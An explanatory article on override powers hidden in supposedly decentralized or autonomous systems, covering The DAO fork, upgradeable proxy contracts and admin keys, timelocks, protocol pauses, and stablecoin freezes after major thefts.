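# Hidden central overrides in systems presented as decentralized or autonomous

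## What an override is, and what "decentralized" and "autonomous" promise

An override is a power to stop, change or reverse what a system does without following its ordinary rules. Bank customers know, for example, that their bank can freeze an account or refuse a payment. Overrides become contentious when the makers of a system present it as having none, or as spreading control of them too widely for a few people to use them. Many of the documented cases come from blockchains, and the same issue arises with AI agents.

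A blockchain is a record of transactions kept in identical copies on many computers, called nodes. Each node runs the same transactions in the same order and rejects any that break the rules in its software, so an alteration on one machine does not spread to the rest. On Ethereum, the chain where the first famous override took place, miners decided in 2016 which transactions came next. They used computing power to win the right to add a block (a batch of transactions) and earned ether (ETH), the chain's currency. Whoever holds an account's private key, a long secret number used to sign transactions, controls the account.

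A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and runs as written when someone calls it. The word "smart" does not imply artificial intelligence. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group whose members make decisions by voting with tokens and whose smart contracts carry out those decisions. The name grew out of earlier talk of decentralized autonomous corporations (Buterin, 2014, *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More*). A layer 2 is a blockchain that records its results on another chain, usually Ethereum, and relies on contracts there, so whoever controls those contracts has power over the whole layer 2.

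An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks using tools, accounts or other software. One company may make the model and another may run the agent, and each can have its own controls.

### Two promises that come apart

Calling a system "decentralized" promises that no small group controls it, and calling it "autonomous" promises that it runs without human intervention. The name "DAO" (decentralized autonomous organization) combines both claims, but a system can meet either one without meeting the other.

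Tether's USDT is a stablecoin, a token that its issuer means to hold at a fixed price, usually one dollar. Transfers go through without an employee approving each one, but Tether can freeze any holder's tokens, so the system runs by itself while one company controls it. By contrast, a fund whose thousands of members vote on every payment may spread control very widely, but nothing happens until people act. The law firm Allen & Overy noted in *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* that the code of a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) can either leave humans out or give them direct control in real time.

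Under *Commentary 3* of the DAO Model Law, a smart contract controlled by an ordinary account is not a DAO, because one entity alone can change how it operates. This holds even if that entity only carries out the result of a broad vote held off the blockchain. A contract with token voting most likely does qualify, even if one entity could in theory hold most of the tokens. Because the test looks at the form of control, it can exclude an organization that many people govern and admit one controlled by a single holder of most of the tokens.

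An unused override makes it harder to tell whether a system is autonomous or only appears to be. A contract may run for years without intervention while somebody holds a key that could replace it overnight. Any claim that nobody controls the contract would have been false from the start.

### The DAO, 2016

The first DAO to draw wide attention was an investment fund on Ethereum called The DAO. It began as a way to raise money for Slock.it, a company that wanted to connect smart locks to the blockchain. In *The History of the DAO and Lessons Learned*, Jentzsch (2016) wrote that the team kept giving token holders more power until the fund no longer belonged to the company. Well-known members of the Ethereum community volunteered as curators, who whitelisted proposals for funding. In four weeks The DAO raised about 12 million ether, then worth roughly $150 million.

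The DAO's promoters advertised "immutable, unstoppable, and irrefutable computer code". Wall (2016), in *Notes from the Vault*, an article for the Atlanta Fed, contrasted that phrase with what followed. Terms on the fund's website, reproduced in Bitcoin Magazine's *A Legal Analysis of the DAO Exploit and Possible Investor Rights*, gave the code priority over any description of it in words.

On 17 June 2016 Ethereum's co-founder, Vitalik Buterin, reported that someone was draining the fund (*CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, 2016). Members who wanted to leave had to use a function named "split", which moved their share into a child DAO, a new contract with the same code. The attacker called "split" and, before that call finished, called it repeatedly from inside it, collecting ether many times in a single transaction. Morris (2016), writing in *Fortune*, put the loss at more than $60 million, about a third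 of the fund. But a waiting period prevented the attacker from taking anything out of the child DAO for about 27 days. In the meantime a group of friendly hackers used the same flaw to move the remaining ether to safety, according to the research blog Hacking Distributed (2016).

A letter signed "The Attacker" soon appeared online. *Ethereum* (nettime's substance investor, 2016), a mailing-list post, reproduces the full text, in which the writer claims 3,641,694 ether as a rightful reward. The writer cited The DAO's own terms to argue that if the code is the contract, using one of its features is not theft, and a fork to take the ether back would be a seizure. CryptoCoinsNews reported that Buterin doubted the signature, but the argument has force whoever wrote it. Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) made much the same argument on the day of the theft. It said that The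 DAO had no specification apart from its code, so there was no standard by which to call the behaviour a bug, and that if the attacker had lost money by mistake, the developers would have kept it. This position is often called "code is law". The same post also said that letting a thief empty the fund would be a depressing end to the experiment, but that if people can reverse a smart contract, it is hard to see its advantage over a paper one.

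Ethereum's developers first tried to freeze the money with a soft fork, a tightening of the rules that takes effect once most miners adopt it. Szilágyi (2016) explained in *DAO Wars* that miners would vote through the gas limit, the cap on computation in each block. If the limit stood at or below 4 million at block 1,800,000, updated miners would refuse every transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its children, including honest splits. A few whitelisted accounts could then retrieve the ether and return it. Two days before the expected start, Lange (2016) disclosed in *Security Alert* that a flaw in the new code exposed the whole network to attack, because attackers could run computations without paying and crowd out legitimate transactions. He advised voting against the freeze until someone found a better solution.

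That left a hard fork, a change that the old rules forbid, so anyone who keeps the old software ends up on a separate chain. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation, the organization behind much of the development, nor any other single entity could make this decision. Carbonvote, a poll weighted by ether holdings, would set the default option in Geth, the node software that Wilcke and Szilágyi worked on. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* gave the final count as 87% in favour. A few days before the fork, Arvicco (2016), in *Let's keep the original censorship-resistant Ethereum going!*, had counted 19% of the vote against and noted that about 22% of miners had opposed the earlier freeze. These percentages measure shares of ether or computing power, not numbers of people.

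The fork took effect on 20 July at block 1,920,000. The software moved about 12 million ether from the attacker's and the friendly hackers' contracts into a recovery contract, without a signature from any key that controlled them. Holders could then exchange 100 DAO tokens for one ether. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, called the transfer an "irregular state change" and reported that roughly 85% of miners had followed the fork. The earlier transactions, including the theft, stayed in the record.

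Some participants kept running the old software, and their chain became Ethereum Classic. Ethereum Classic (2016) adopted "code is law" in a declaration of independence and allowed forks only to upgrade the technology, never to change the ledger. Its supporters objected that units of ether were no longer interchangeable once a majority could condemn their owner, and asked who would judge right and wrong in a community without common laws or beliefs. They also complained that the organizers had first described the carbonvote as unofficial and then relied on it. Buterin (2016), in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, committed the Foundation's resources to the forked chain and pointed out that everyone who had held ether before the split now held both coins. Burns (2025), in *Why Ethereum Classic Endures*, still described the refusal as a moral commitment.

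The fork broke the promise of autonomy, but whether it also broke the promise of decentralization is less clear. Thousands of people had to choose to run the new software, and those who refused kept a working chain, an option users don't have when a keyholder triggers an override. But a small group of developers wrote the change, chose which poll would count and set the deadline, and most users leave software on its default settings. The power to make the change lay with the people who maintained and ran Ethereum, one level below The DAO's own code, so inspecting the contract alone would not have revealed it.

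### The case for overrides and the case against

Five days after the theft, Bill Marino, a lawyer and computer scientist, argued in Hacking Distributed (2016) that better testing would never catch every mistake and that contracts therefore need "escape hatches". The DAO had none. If a quorum of members or the curators had been able to switch off the split function, they could have stopped the drain soon after someone noticed it. Marino pointed to contract law, which has let people undo bad bargains since the Roman Republic. Wall added an economist's reason. Code that nobody can change has to settle everything in advance, whereas the parties to ordinary contracts leave gaps on purpose, because foreseeing every event costs too much, and fill them later by renegotiating or going to court.

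Wall was less happy with how Ethereum had filled its gap. When a community votes on a dispute, its members may vote for their own commercial interests, whereas parties to a contract usually want a disinterested judge. Hacking Distributed's *A Decentralized Escape Hatch for DAOs* (2016) described worse problems with overrides controlled by keyholders. Keyholders can intervene for their own gain, and others can coerce them or steal their keys. Keyholders may also be legally liable for failing to act, so few people wanted the job after The DAO.

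The post proposed a safeguard that doesn't depend on the keyholders. Every payment would be held for, say, 24 hours. During that time, a quorum of participants could cancel it, or an automatic check could cancel it if the ether paid out didn't match the tokens cashed in. The check would have caught this theft. The quorum is a weaker safeguard because it works only if enough members are watching and can vote in time. The hold would also delay every honest payment.

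### Scope and authority

Much of this dispute turns on how far an override reaches and who can set it off. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, made those two questions the axes of a classification. Scope has five levels:

- network: the whole chain
- asset: one token, wherever people hold it
- protocol: one application
- module: one function of an application, such as loan liquidations, while the rest keeps working
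- account: particular addresses

Authority has three forms. A signer set is a fixed group of one or more keyholders. A delegated body is a council or committee with limited emergency powers. A governance process is a formal vote or a broad coordinated effort.

The 2016 fork was a network-level action taken through a governance process. Responses to the theft of about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in October 2026, described in Torpey's *Masks Off* (2026), illustrate the other two forms of authority. Tether froze more than 1.567 billion USDT, an asset-level action by a signer set. The Security Council of Arbitrum, a layer 2, moved about $30 million out of the attacker's control, an account-level action by a delegated body. These scopes can overlap. Elem and Talmon list Tether's freezes under both asset and account because the power covers the whole token, but each use affects chosen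 addresses.

They also wrote the choice of an override as a sum to minimize, which they test against records of 705 exploits:

expected cost = standing cost + Σ probability of event × (time to contain it × damage per unit of time + disruption)

The standing cost is the loss of trust caused by the override's mere existence, and a protocol incurs it even if no emergency ever happens. An authority that can act faster contains an attack sooner but raises the standing cost. A narrower scope reduces disruption to bystanders. The formula makes the trade-off clear, but it understates the danger of a theft that the override itself makes possible. It assumes that the probabilities of events do not depend on which override the designers choose, so such a theft has no term of its own and can only be counted in the standing cost. The formula also counts disruption once, however long a pause lasts. Elem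 and Talmon defend this by arguing that a three-hour pause does not do three times the harm of a one-hour pause, which is reasonable at that scale, but the argument is doubtful for a pause that lasts weeks.

### Four degrees of concealment

Neither axis measures whether users know that the power exists. Having an override and hiding it are separate matters, and the hiding comes in degrees:

1. Undisclosed: the holders have told nobody outside, and no public code or document reveals the power.
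2. Visible only in code: anyone may read the program and find the power, but no description in ordinary language mentions it.
3. Disclosed but contradicted: the terms or technical documents state the power, while the marketing denies it or implies that it does not exist.
4. Plainly disclosed: the holders state the power where users will see it before they commit money or trust.

Public code may inform fewer people than its publishers suppose. Bitcoin Magazine observed that an investor in The DAO would have had to read and understand the program to know what it did. Slock.it had the designer of Solidity, the language the program was written in, review the code, but the flaw remained. A function that lets an owner stop withdrawals is easier to spot than a subtle bug, but only for someone who reads code.

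The 2016 fork is closest to the second degree. Anyone who understood that node operators choose their own software could have realized that they might change the ledger together. But Ethereum publicly promised applications free of "third party interference".

After the Binance freezes, the journalist Izabella Kaminska, whom Torpey quotes, accused the industry of having intermediaries that operate openly while pretending to be very different from banks, which is close to the third degree. She said she saw nothing wrong with freezing stolen money, but objected that crypto had promised the opposite.

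## Upgrade keys and how they replace a contract's code

Nobody can edit a smart contract's code once it is on Ethereum. Many contracts can still change what they do because their developers split them into two parts and kept the power to replace one. This power, called the upgrade authority, is the broadest override an application can have because its holder can rewrite every rule at once. In many contracts, the authority belongs to whoever holds a single admin key, a cryptographic key that gives access to privileged functions.

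Developers may want to change a contract after release, either to fix a flaw like the one in The DAO or to add features. *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* (2024) describes both as difficult when the code is immutable. Consensys Diligence's *Upgradeability Is a Bug* (2019) argued against making contracts upgradeable. People can put money into a stranger's contract without trusting the stranger because they can read the code and know that it will not change. If the code can be replaced, they have to trust the stranger again.

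Ethereum's developer guide, *Upgrading smart contracts*, distinguishes upgradeability from mutability, because an upgrade puts new logic in a different contract and leaves the old code unchanged. Calling each contract immutable can therefore be accurate but misleading, since the project may keep the power to change everything its users rely on.

### How a proxy works

The usual method needs two contracts. The proxy has a permanent address, holds the assets and the records of who owns them, and stores the address of the other contract. That other contract, the logic contract, contains the working code but none of the money. Bodell, Meisami and Duan (2023), in *Proxy Hunting*, described how the two fit together. A withdrawal, for example, takes four steps:

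1. The user sends the call to the proxy's address.
2. The proxy has no withdrawal function of its own, so its fallback function runs. This function handles any call that the contract does not recognize.
3. The fallback function looks up the stored address and uses an instruction named "delegatecall" to run the logic contract's code as if it belonged to the proxy. The code therefore changes the proxy's records and pays out the proxy's money.
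4. The proxy passes the result back to the user.

To upgrade, the authority deploys a new logic contract and calls a function that replaces the old logic contract's address stored in the proxy. Users still call the proxy's address and their balances are unchanged, but their calls now run the new code. Salehi, Clark and Mannan (2022) noted in *Not so immutable* that users might not be aware of the proxy.

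The upgrade function creates a technical problem of its own. Ethereum identifies a function by four bytes computed from its name and inputs, so a function in the logic contract can accidentally share an identifier with the proxy's upgrade function. The main variants of the pattern avoid such clashes in different ways:

- A transparent proxy checks who is calling. The admin's calls go to the proxy's own functions, and everyone else's go to the logic contract.
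- UUPS, the Universal Upgradeable Proxy Standard, puts the upgrade function in the logic contract. If a new version leaves that function out, nobody can upgrade the contract again.
- A beacon is a third contract that stores the logic contract's address. Many proxies can look up the address there, so one change upgrades all of them.

The admin's address is public, and the ERC-1967 standard reserves a fixed storage slot for it in the proxy. Salehi and colleagues read that slot through an Ethereum node and then checked whether the address contained code. An address without code is an ordinary account controlled by one private key. Otherwise, the admin is another contract, and the search continues there. That contract may be a voting system, a further proxy or a multisig, which acts only when a set number of its keyholders sign, such as 9 of 12. UUPS and beacon systems keep the upgrade function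 outside the proxy, so readers have to find that function and check which callers it accepts. Etherscan, a website for browsing Ethereum's records, labels the common types of proxy. Users can see from these labels how a contract upgrades, but not who holds the keys.

A contract without a proxy can still give its owner dangerous powers. *Definition and Detection of Centralization Defects in Smart Contracts* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a token whose owner can set the transfer fee. If the owner sets the fee to 100%, the owner receives the full amount of every transfer, without any change to the code.

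On a layer 2, whoever can upgrade the layer 2's own contracts on Ethereum may also hold this power from outside the application. Arbitrum's Security Council can make such upgrades.

### A savings contract with a new destination

Suppose a savings contract holds 10,000 ether for 3,000 depositors. Its logic contract has a deposit function and a withdrawal function that never pays anyone more than their own balance. An auditor who reads only the logic contract finds nothing wrong.

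The admin then deploys a second logic contract with one extra function, "collect", which sends everything to the admin. The new contract holds no money itself. The admin points the proxy at the new code and calls "collect" at the proxy's address. The new code runs on the proxy's assets, so all 10,000 ether go to the admin. The admin can switch the code and call "collect" in a single transaction, which leaves the depositors no time to react.

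The admin can restore the old code afterwards. Salehi and colleagues described a case at Bent Finance, an investment service, where someone used the admin key to take tokens worth $12 million and then installed a clean version of the code to hide the theft.

A timelock forces a delay between announcing a privileged action and carrying it out. Suppose a timelock contract with a 48-hour delay now holds the admin role in the example. The admin must publicly announce the new logic contract's address, then wait 48 hours before upgrading. Some developers write the delay into the proxy itself. Bodell and colleagues examined one exchange's proxy in which a function records the proposed address and a date two weeks ahead, and the upgrade function fails until that date.

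What matters to depositors is the exit window, the time they have to withdraw after learning of a change and before it takes effect:

exit window = timelock − time to notice − time to withdraw

With a 48-hour timelock, depositors who notice an upgrade after 6 hours and can withdraw at once have 48 − 6 − 0 = 42 hours to leave. If withdrawals go through a 7-day (168-hour) queue, the exit window becomes 48 − 6 − 168 = −126 hours. The new code takes over more than five days before the first worried depositor reaches the front of the queue, and from then on it controls the queue as well. The project could truthfully advertise a 48-hour timelock even though nobody who reacted to the upgrade could withdraw before it took effect. The timelock would have to exceed 174 hours, or seven and a quarter days, to leave any exit window.

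The time to notice is the hardest of the three to estimate. Somebody has to watch for announcements, read the new code, recognize the danger and warn the others. A malicious function in a large and otherwise useful update could take far longer than 6 hours to find.

Delays also hold up repairs. In September 2021 an upgrade to Compound, a large lending protocol, introduced a bug that the developers could not fix at once because upgrades had a seven-day delay. Bodell and colleagues put the resulting loss at $100 million in tokens. They recommended adding either an emergency upgrade or a way to pause the system until the fix takes effect. An emergency upgrade that skips the delay also removes users' time to withdraw, so anyone who steals that power can empty the contract immediately. The power to pause can be used to trap deposits, but not to change the contract's code.

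### Who holds the key

The same upgrade function carries very different risks depending on who can call it.

| Arrangement | What the holders can still do | What an attacker needs | When a bug appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single key | Replace all the code immediately | One key | One person can install a fix at once |
| Multisig, such as 9 of 12 | Replace all the code once nine keyholders sign | Nine signatures, by theft or deception | The fix waits for signatures |
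| Multisig with timelock | Replace all the code after the delay | Nine signatures, and nobody able to cancel in time | The fix waits for signatures and then for the delay |
| Renounced or immutable code | Nothing through an upgrade | A flaw in the code | Nobody can fix it, and users have to move |

A multisig spreads power only if different people hold the keys. Salehi and colleagues warned that one party may control all of them, which would make the arrangement "security theatre". They also noted that a single keyholder may promise to follow a community vote, but that nothing guarantees the keyholder will keep that promise.

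An admin renounces the role by transferring it to an address that nobody controls. This gives up only that role, so a contract with no upgrade admin may still have an owner who can set fees or create tokens.

Uniswap v2, an exchange that runs on Ethereum, is the best-known example of code without an upgrade authority. One address can switch on a protocol fee, which diverts part of the trading fees, but it cannot replace the code or take deposits. *Noncustodiality Is Not a Philosophical Question. It’s a Security One* (Egalité, 2026) therefore slightly overstates the case when it says that Uniswap v2 has no admin keys, no upgrade path and no need for users to trust its team.

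Egalité writes for Morpho, a lending protocol with an interest in the argument, but the distinction between code risk and control risk is useful. Code risk comes from flaws in the program, and auditors look mainly for those. Control risk is the danger that someone misuses legitimate access. It gets less attention, and Egalité argued that attackers have moved on to it. Immutable code removes the control risk that comes from upgrades. Egalité also wrote that immutable code rules out any theft that drains the funds in one transaction, but The DAO's attacker took ether that way without an admin key.

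When immutable code turns out to have a bug, its developers can deploy a corrected contract at a new address and persuade users to move. Uniswap releases new versions this way, and Salehi and colleagues found that versions 1 and 2 still worked after version 3 was released. This method suits improvements better than emergencies, because users who have not heard about the new contract remain exposed to the bug. The other option is to change the chain itself, as Ethereum did in 2016, which Salehi and colleagues counted as the only such case up to 2022.

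Contracts can also become immutable by accident. Bodell and colleagues traced one case to an upgrade that added stored variables, one of which overlapped the proxy's record of its owner's address. When the owner later closed a sale, the new code wrote a zero over the last digit of that address. Only the owner could upgrade the contract, and the altered address no longer matched the owner's key. The researchers also found 213 other contracts in which a careless upgrade could permanently remove the upgrade function.

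### How common these powers are

Large surveys have found that between 1% and 5% of contracts are upgradeable, depending mainly on what they count. Bodell and colleagues analysed the published source code of 861,657 contracts on eight chains and found 8,815 upgradeable proxies, or 1.02%. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (Qasse, Hamdaqa and Jónsson, 2024) reports a share of 3% among more than 44 million Ethereum contracts. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues, 2025) identified proxies by their behaviour instead of their source code. It covered all 50.8 million contracts that existed by September 2022, classed 14.2% as proxies and found that 32.2% of those proxies allow upgrades. Together, these figures imply that about 4.6% of all contracts are upgradeable.

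Higher figures usually include proxies that nobody can upgrade. *Uncovering Hidden Proxy Smart Contracts for Finding Collision Vulnerabilities in Ethereum* (2025) reports that 54.2% of more than 36 million live contracts are proxies, but many of these point permanently to one address, which is a cheap way to copy a contract. Copies also inflate the totals. Salehi and colleagues found 1.4 million proxies in less than a year of transactions but only about 13,000 separate systems, because services such as the marketplace OpenSea gave every user a proxy. Detection is also error-prone. Meisami and Bodell (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Upgradeable Smart Contract Patterns*, rejected about 70% of the contracts that the original version of their detector had flagged as upgradeable.

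These percentages don't measure the money at stake, but the upgradeable proxies that Bodell and colleagues found held more than $3 billion in September 2022. Across contracts as a whole, key holders seldom use their power to upgrade. Qasse and colleagues found that only 0.34% of upgradeable contracts had ever been upgraded. They also found that about 90% of contracts had recorded only one transaction, usually their own creation, so the upgrade rate among contracts that people actually use could be much higher.

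Salehi and colleagues went on to ask who controlled the upgrades. They examined 7,470 upgradeable systems that were active between September 2020 and July 2021:

- A single key controlled 3,558 of them, or 48%.
- A multisig of a known type controlled 988, or 13%.
- The other 2,924 had token voting or some arrangement that the researchers could not classify.

Some of the unclassified systems turned out to use unfamiliar kinds of multisig, so 13% is a minimum. The data are also more than five years old, and a small abandoned project counts as much as a large one.

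More recently, in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) examined how much a thief could reach by using a quantum computer to work out admin keys. They took the 500 contracts with the most ether and searched their event logs, the public notices that contracts emit as they run. They classed a contract as subject to an admin key if its logs recorded a change of admin, an upgrade or a transfer of ownership. At least 70 of the 500 contracts (14%) met this test, and together they held about 2.5 million ether.

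Event logs are weak evidence of who controls a contract today. Under the common standard for ownership, a contract emits the same notice when an owner gives up the role as when a new owner takes over, so the test can flag a contract that no longer has an owner. It also flags owners with trivial powers, and it treats a single key, a multisig and a public vote alike. A contract with custom admin functions, however, may emit none of the three notices, and the researchers' chart would then label it "Immutable / Trustless (Safe)". The researchers gave no error rate with their count.

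Ranking contracts by ether also leaves out most of the value under admin control. Babbush and colleagues separately estimated that contracts with admin keys govern about $200 billion in stablecoins and other tokens that represent outside assets. They added that some emergency accounts can bypass a timelock and install new code. Users of contracts with such an account may have no time to withdraw before the code changes, however long the official delay.

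Lin and colleagues looked beyond upgrades to any design that makes one account a single point of failure. They collected 597 posts from a question-and-answer site for Ethereum developers and 117 audit reports, and kept the 139 posts and 49 reports that dealt with relevant contract flaws. Two researchers sorted these into six "centralization defects". The team then built a tool to search for these defects in the source code of 244,424 Ethereum contracts, after removing duplicates and contracts with fewer than two transactions.

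| Defect | Contracts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Managers can change critical settings with no timelock | 74,154 | 30.34% |
| One key can change critical settings | 74,008 | 30.28% |
| One key can create unlimited tokens | 5,947 | 2.43% |
| One key can upgrade a proxy | 3,422 | 1.40% |
| The contract relies on data from one other contract | 2,443 | 1.00% |
| One key can destroy the contract | 1,525 | 0.62% |

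In all, 82,446 contracts (33.7%) had at least one defect. The first two rows are not independent, because the tool looks for the same owner-only functions in both cases and then checks for a different missing safeguard in each. Reliance on one data source is a weakness but not an override.

The true share is probably higher than a third. When the researchers checked samples by hand, about 94% of the tool's reports were correct, but 14 of 96 contracts it had passed as clean had a defect. Applying both rates to the whole set gives roughly 100,000 contracts, or 41%, but this is a loose estimate because the second rate comes from only 96 contracts.

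The tool reads only source code, so it cannot detect when an owner has handed control to a separate multisig or timelock. Lin and colleagues searched transaction records for such handovers and found that they explained less than 2% of the reports for each defect. This is hard to reconcile with Salehi and colleagues' finding that a multisig controlled 13% of upgradeable systems. One possible explanation is that the search covered only transfers of ownership, so it would miss contracts owned by a multisig from the start.

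Timelocks seem to be rare. Bodell and colleagues found that only 30 of 8,815 upgradeable proxies imposed a delay in their own code, though this count misses delays that a separate contract enforces.

After $285 million was stolen from Drift, a trading protocol on the Solana blockchain, *Who Controls Your DeFi Deposits?* (nickrhill, 2026), a small audit, compared the admin powers of six large lending protocols, two on Ethereum and four on Solana. On both Ethereum protocols, rule changes were visible for one to two days before taking effect, and a separate committee could cancel them. On all four Solana protocols, admins could act instantly. Multisigs and timelocks also work on Solana, so nickrhill attributed the difference to custom, not technology.

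One person did the audit in about 20 hours by directing an AI coding agent, and scored each protocol on a ten-part index. Its sample of six protocols is too small to describe two ecosystems. Even the Ethereum delays protect lenders only if they can withdraw in time, and a lending protocol cannot repay deposits that borrowers still hold.

The audit has had corrections since publication, and nickrhill treats the GitHub version, which has an errata section, as authoritative. On 22 April 2026, nickrhill added a note to the original article after an attacker created about 116,500 unbacked tokens and used them as collateral to borrow ether from Aave, one of the protocols with a timelock. Aave faced up to $230 million in bad debt. In the note, nickrhill explains that the index measures what admins can do to users' funds, not whether a protocol accepts unsafe collateral, so a good score does not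 mean that deposits are safe. The timelock had no bearing on this attack. Aave's emergency guardian, a different override, froze the affected markets within hours.

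## Pauses, freezes and blacklists

Most emergency powers are narrower than an upgrade authority because their holders can stop transactions but cannot rewrite a contract's rules. A pause stops some or all of a protocol's functions for everyone. A freeze makes particular assets or accounts unusable and usually relies on a blacklist of addresses to block. The people who run an application, a token or a whole chain can each hold such a power, so several of them may use their powers in response to the same theft.

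### Pausing a protocol

A contract that can be paused stores a switch that functions such as trading check before they run. If the switch is on, these functions fail, so one transaction from an authorized account can stop them all. The developers choose in advance which functions check the switch, which limits the harm that whoever controls the account can do by pausing.

Balancer is an exchange where people trade against pools of tokens that other users have deposited. According to its documentation page *Emergency Pause*, a pause stops trading and new deposits but never withdrawals, so nobody can use it to trap deposits. A multisig first held the power to pause. Its members might not coordinate quickly enough in an emergency, so a handful of people in different time zones also received control of an ordinary account that could trigger a pause.

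The power to pause the main contracts of Balancer's version 2 also expired after their first three months, when, according to the documentation, "Balancer V2 becomes unstoppable". Separate contracts called factories create the pools, and each factory sets the pause window for its pools. The window for version 5 of the Composable Stable Pool was six months.

In April 2024 Balancer's *Payload PR*, a proposal to the exchange's DAO, set out a sixth version (v6) with a four-year pause window, ending in February 2028. Any pool still paused then would restart automatically within six months. The proposers argued that a working pause could have prevented every loss in a theft the year before. They also warned that somebody might coerce the DAO or its multisig into pausing the pools and then removing everyone's right to restart them. Users could still withdraw, but the exchange would no longer work.

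On 3 November 2025 an attacker exploited a rounding error in these pools, and losses across several chains reached about $128 million. The code always rounded token amounts down, and a comment beside it described the impact as "expected to be minimal". Rekt's *Balancer*, an account of the theft, explains that the attacker first pushed pool balances very low, where rounding matters most, and then made more than 65 tiny swaps in one transaction.

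Hypernative, a security company that monitored the pools, detected abnormal swaps at 07:46 UTC. Its emergency controls triggered within 20 minutes, and a minute later every v6 pool that could be paused had stopped. Nobody could pause the v5 pools, because their factory dates from July 2023 and its six-month pause window had closed almost two years earlier. About 15 minutes after the v6 pools stopped, another security company, PeckShield, counted $70.8 million in losses, and the total kept rising.

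The pause protected $19.3 million in deposits, according to the news site AMBCrypto, equal to about 15% of what Balancer users lost. Large depositors withdrew safely afterwards. The difference between the v5 and v6 pools is good evidence that the pause helped, but the attacker may have had other reasons to start with v5.

A longer window would not always be enough. Rekt cites the auditing company OpenZeppelin, which traced the flaw in this type of pool to a change made on 20 September 2021. Even a four-year window that opened that day would have closed about six weeks before the theft. According to Elem and Talmon, a fixed window makes a protocol more convincingly immutable but leaves users without protection from flaws discovered later. Closing the v5 factory, as the 2024 proposal planned, could prevent new v5 pools but could not protect money in the old ones. Balancer's pause also did not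 cover the 27 other projects that had copied its flawed code.

Without a pause, rescuers had to reach the money before the thieves did, as friendly hackers had done for The DAO in 2016. Balancer later reported that it had moved about $4.1 million out of exposed pools with help from the auditing company Certora, and that outside rescuers had recovered another $3.9 million.

After the theft, Hypernative asked for the power to pause individual pools in version 3 of Balancer and, in the worst case, the central vault on each network. An automated monitor can act faster than a committee whose members may be asleep. But this power would let an outside company stop the exchange, and Hypernative had a commercial interest in the service it recommended.

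Lido, a service that stakes users' ether (locks it up to help secure Ethereum in return for rewards), further limits the power of those who can pause it. Its GateSeal contract fixes which committee can trigger the pause, which contracts stop, how long they stay stopped and when the committee's power to pause expires. Because the pause is short, the committee can't use it to shut the protocol down indefinitely, but it may also end before Lido's DAO has agreed on a repair and carried it out.

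### How StakeWise took tokens back

Some of the tokens stolen from Balancer were osETH and osGNO. StakeWise, another staking service, issues them to people who stake through it. Its DAO owned both token contracts and could appoint "controllers", accounts able to create tokens or destroy them in anyone's wallet. DL News' *Balancer hacker loses $20m after StakeWise uses loophole to take back funds* describes how the seven members of an emergency multisig used this power on the night of the theft:

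1. They made the DAO's wallet a controller of both tokens.
2. They destroyed the tokens in the attacker's wallet.
3. They created the same number in the DAO's own wallets.
4. They removed the controller role again.

The operation recovered all of the stolen osGNO and 73.5% of the stolen osETH for the victims, together worth about $20.7 million. A freeze would only have kept the attacker from using those tokens.

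StakeWise called the ability a loophole and did not want the multisig's powers to be used again after this first time. The same four steps would have worked against any holder, so a thief who gained control of the multisig could have taken everyone's tokens. StakeWise's *Renounce osETH & osGNO Token Contract Ownership From the DAO Address* therefore asked the DAO to give up ownership of both contracts. The multisig would remain, but only to block malicious DAO transactions.

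If the DAO gave up ownership, it could no longer appoint new controllers, which would limit how it can develop the tokens. For osGNO, StakeWise suggested keeping ownership until it had launched a planned feature that needed a new controller. Victims of a later theft would also lose the remedy that had just worked.

The vote closed on 12 December 2025 with 100% in favour, according to DefiLlama's *StakeWise*, a list of the DAO's proposals. A vote to give up a power takes effect only when someone carries out the transaction, so a cautious holder would check who currently owns each token contract.

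### How an issuer blocks an address

Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest stablecoins (USDT and USDC), can block an address without help from the chain's operators. Each token's contract contains a blacklist, and the issuer freezes an address by using an authorized key to add it to the list. The contract checks the list before each transfer and rejects any transfer out of a blocked address. The owner still has the private key and can see the balance, but cannot spend the tokens or redeem them for dollars. Ether and other tokens at the same address are unaffected. Circle discloses this power under the name "Blocked Addresses" in its terms, which Elem and Talmon cite.

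The theft from Binance on 29 October 2026 led to the largest known use of these lists. The thieves took $6.3 billion in 20 minutes, according to *Crypto* (Santi, 2026), an economist's critical essay on the freezes. Tether made its first major freeze 37 minutes after the money reached the thieves' wallets, and Circle followed a few minutes later. Together they froze $2.38 billion that day, according to Reuters' *Tether, Circle freeze $2.38 billion after Binance reports security incident* (2026). Tether froze about $1.57 billion of it. Circle froze $823 million, according to *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (Chowdhary, 2026).

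Ripple also froze about $200 million of assets, according to a Binance co-founder whom Torpey cites. World Liberty Financial, which has also blacklisted the investor Justin Sun, froze tens of millions of its stablecoin, USD1. Binance put the total frozen at roughly $3 billion, a little under half of what the thieves took.

Much of the rest escaped because a blacklist covers only one token. According to Santi, the thieves expected the freezes and swapped their tokens for ether within the hour, even when they lost up to a quarter of the value by doing so. Ether has no issuer who can block an address. The chain's operators can still act together, but when they did so in 2016, it took weeks.

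Freezes can also affect the wrong people, because stolen tokens pass quickly through many hands. Daodu (2026) reported in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* that not all frozen wallets belonged to the hackers.

### When issuers freeze, and who can object

Earlier in 2026, Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, had said that the company would freeze tokens only if a court or a law enforcement agency told it to. Critics had already complained that Circle acted slowly or not at all after thefts. Torpey reported that this time it acted within about an hour. That would fit the stated policy only if officials had told it to act within that hour. Amanda Fischer of Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that issuers freeze tokens when it is convenient and only sometimes claim to need a court order.

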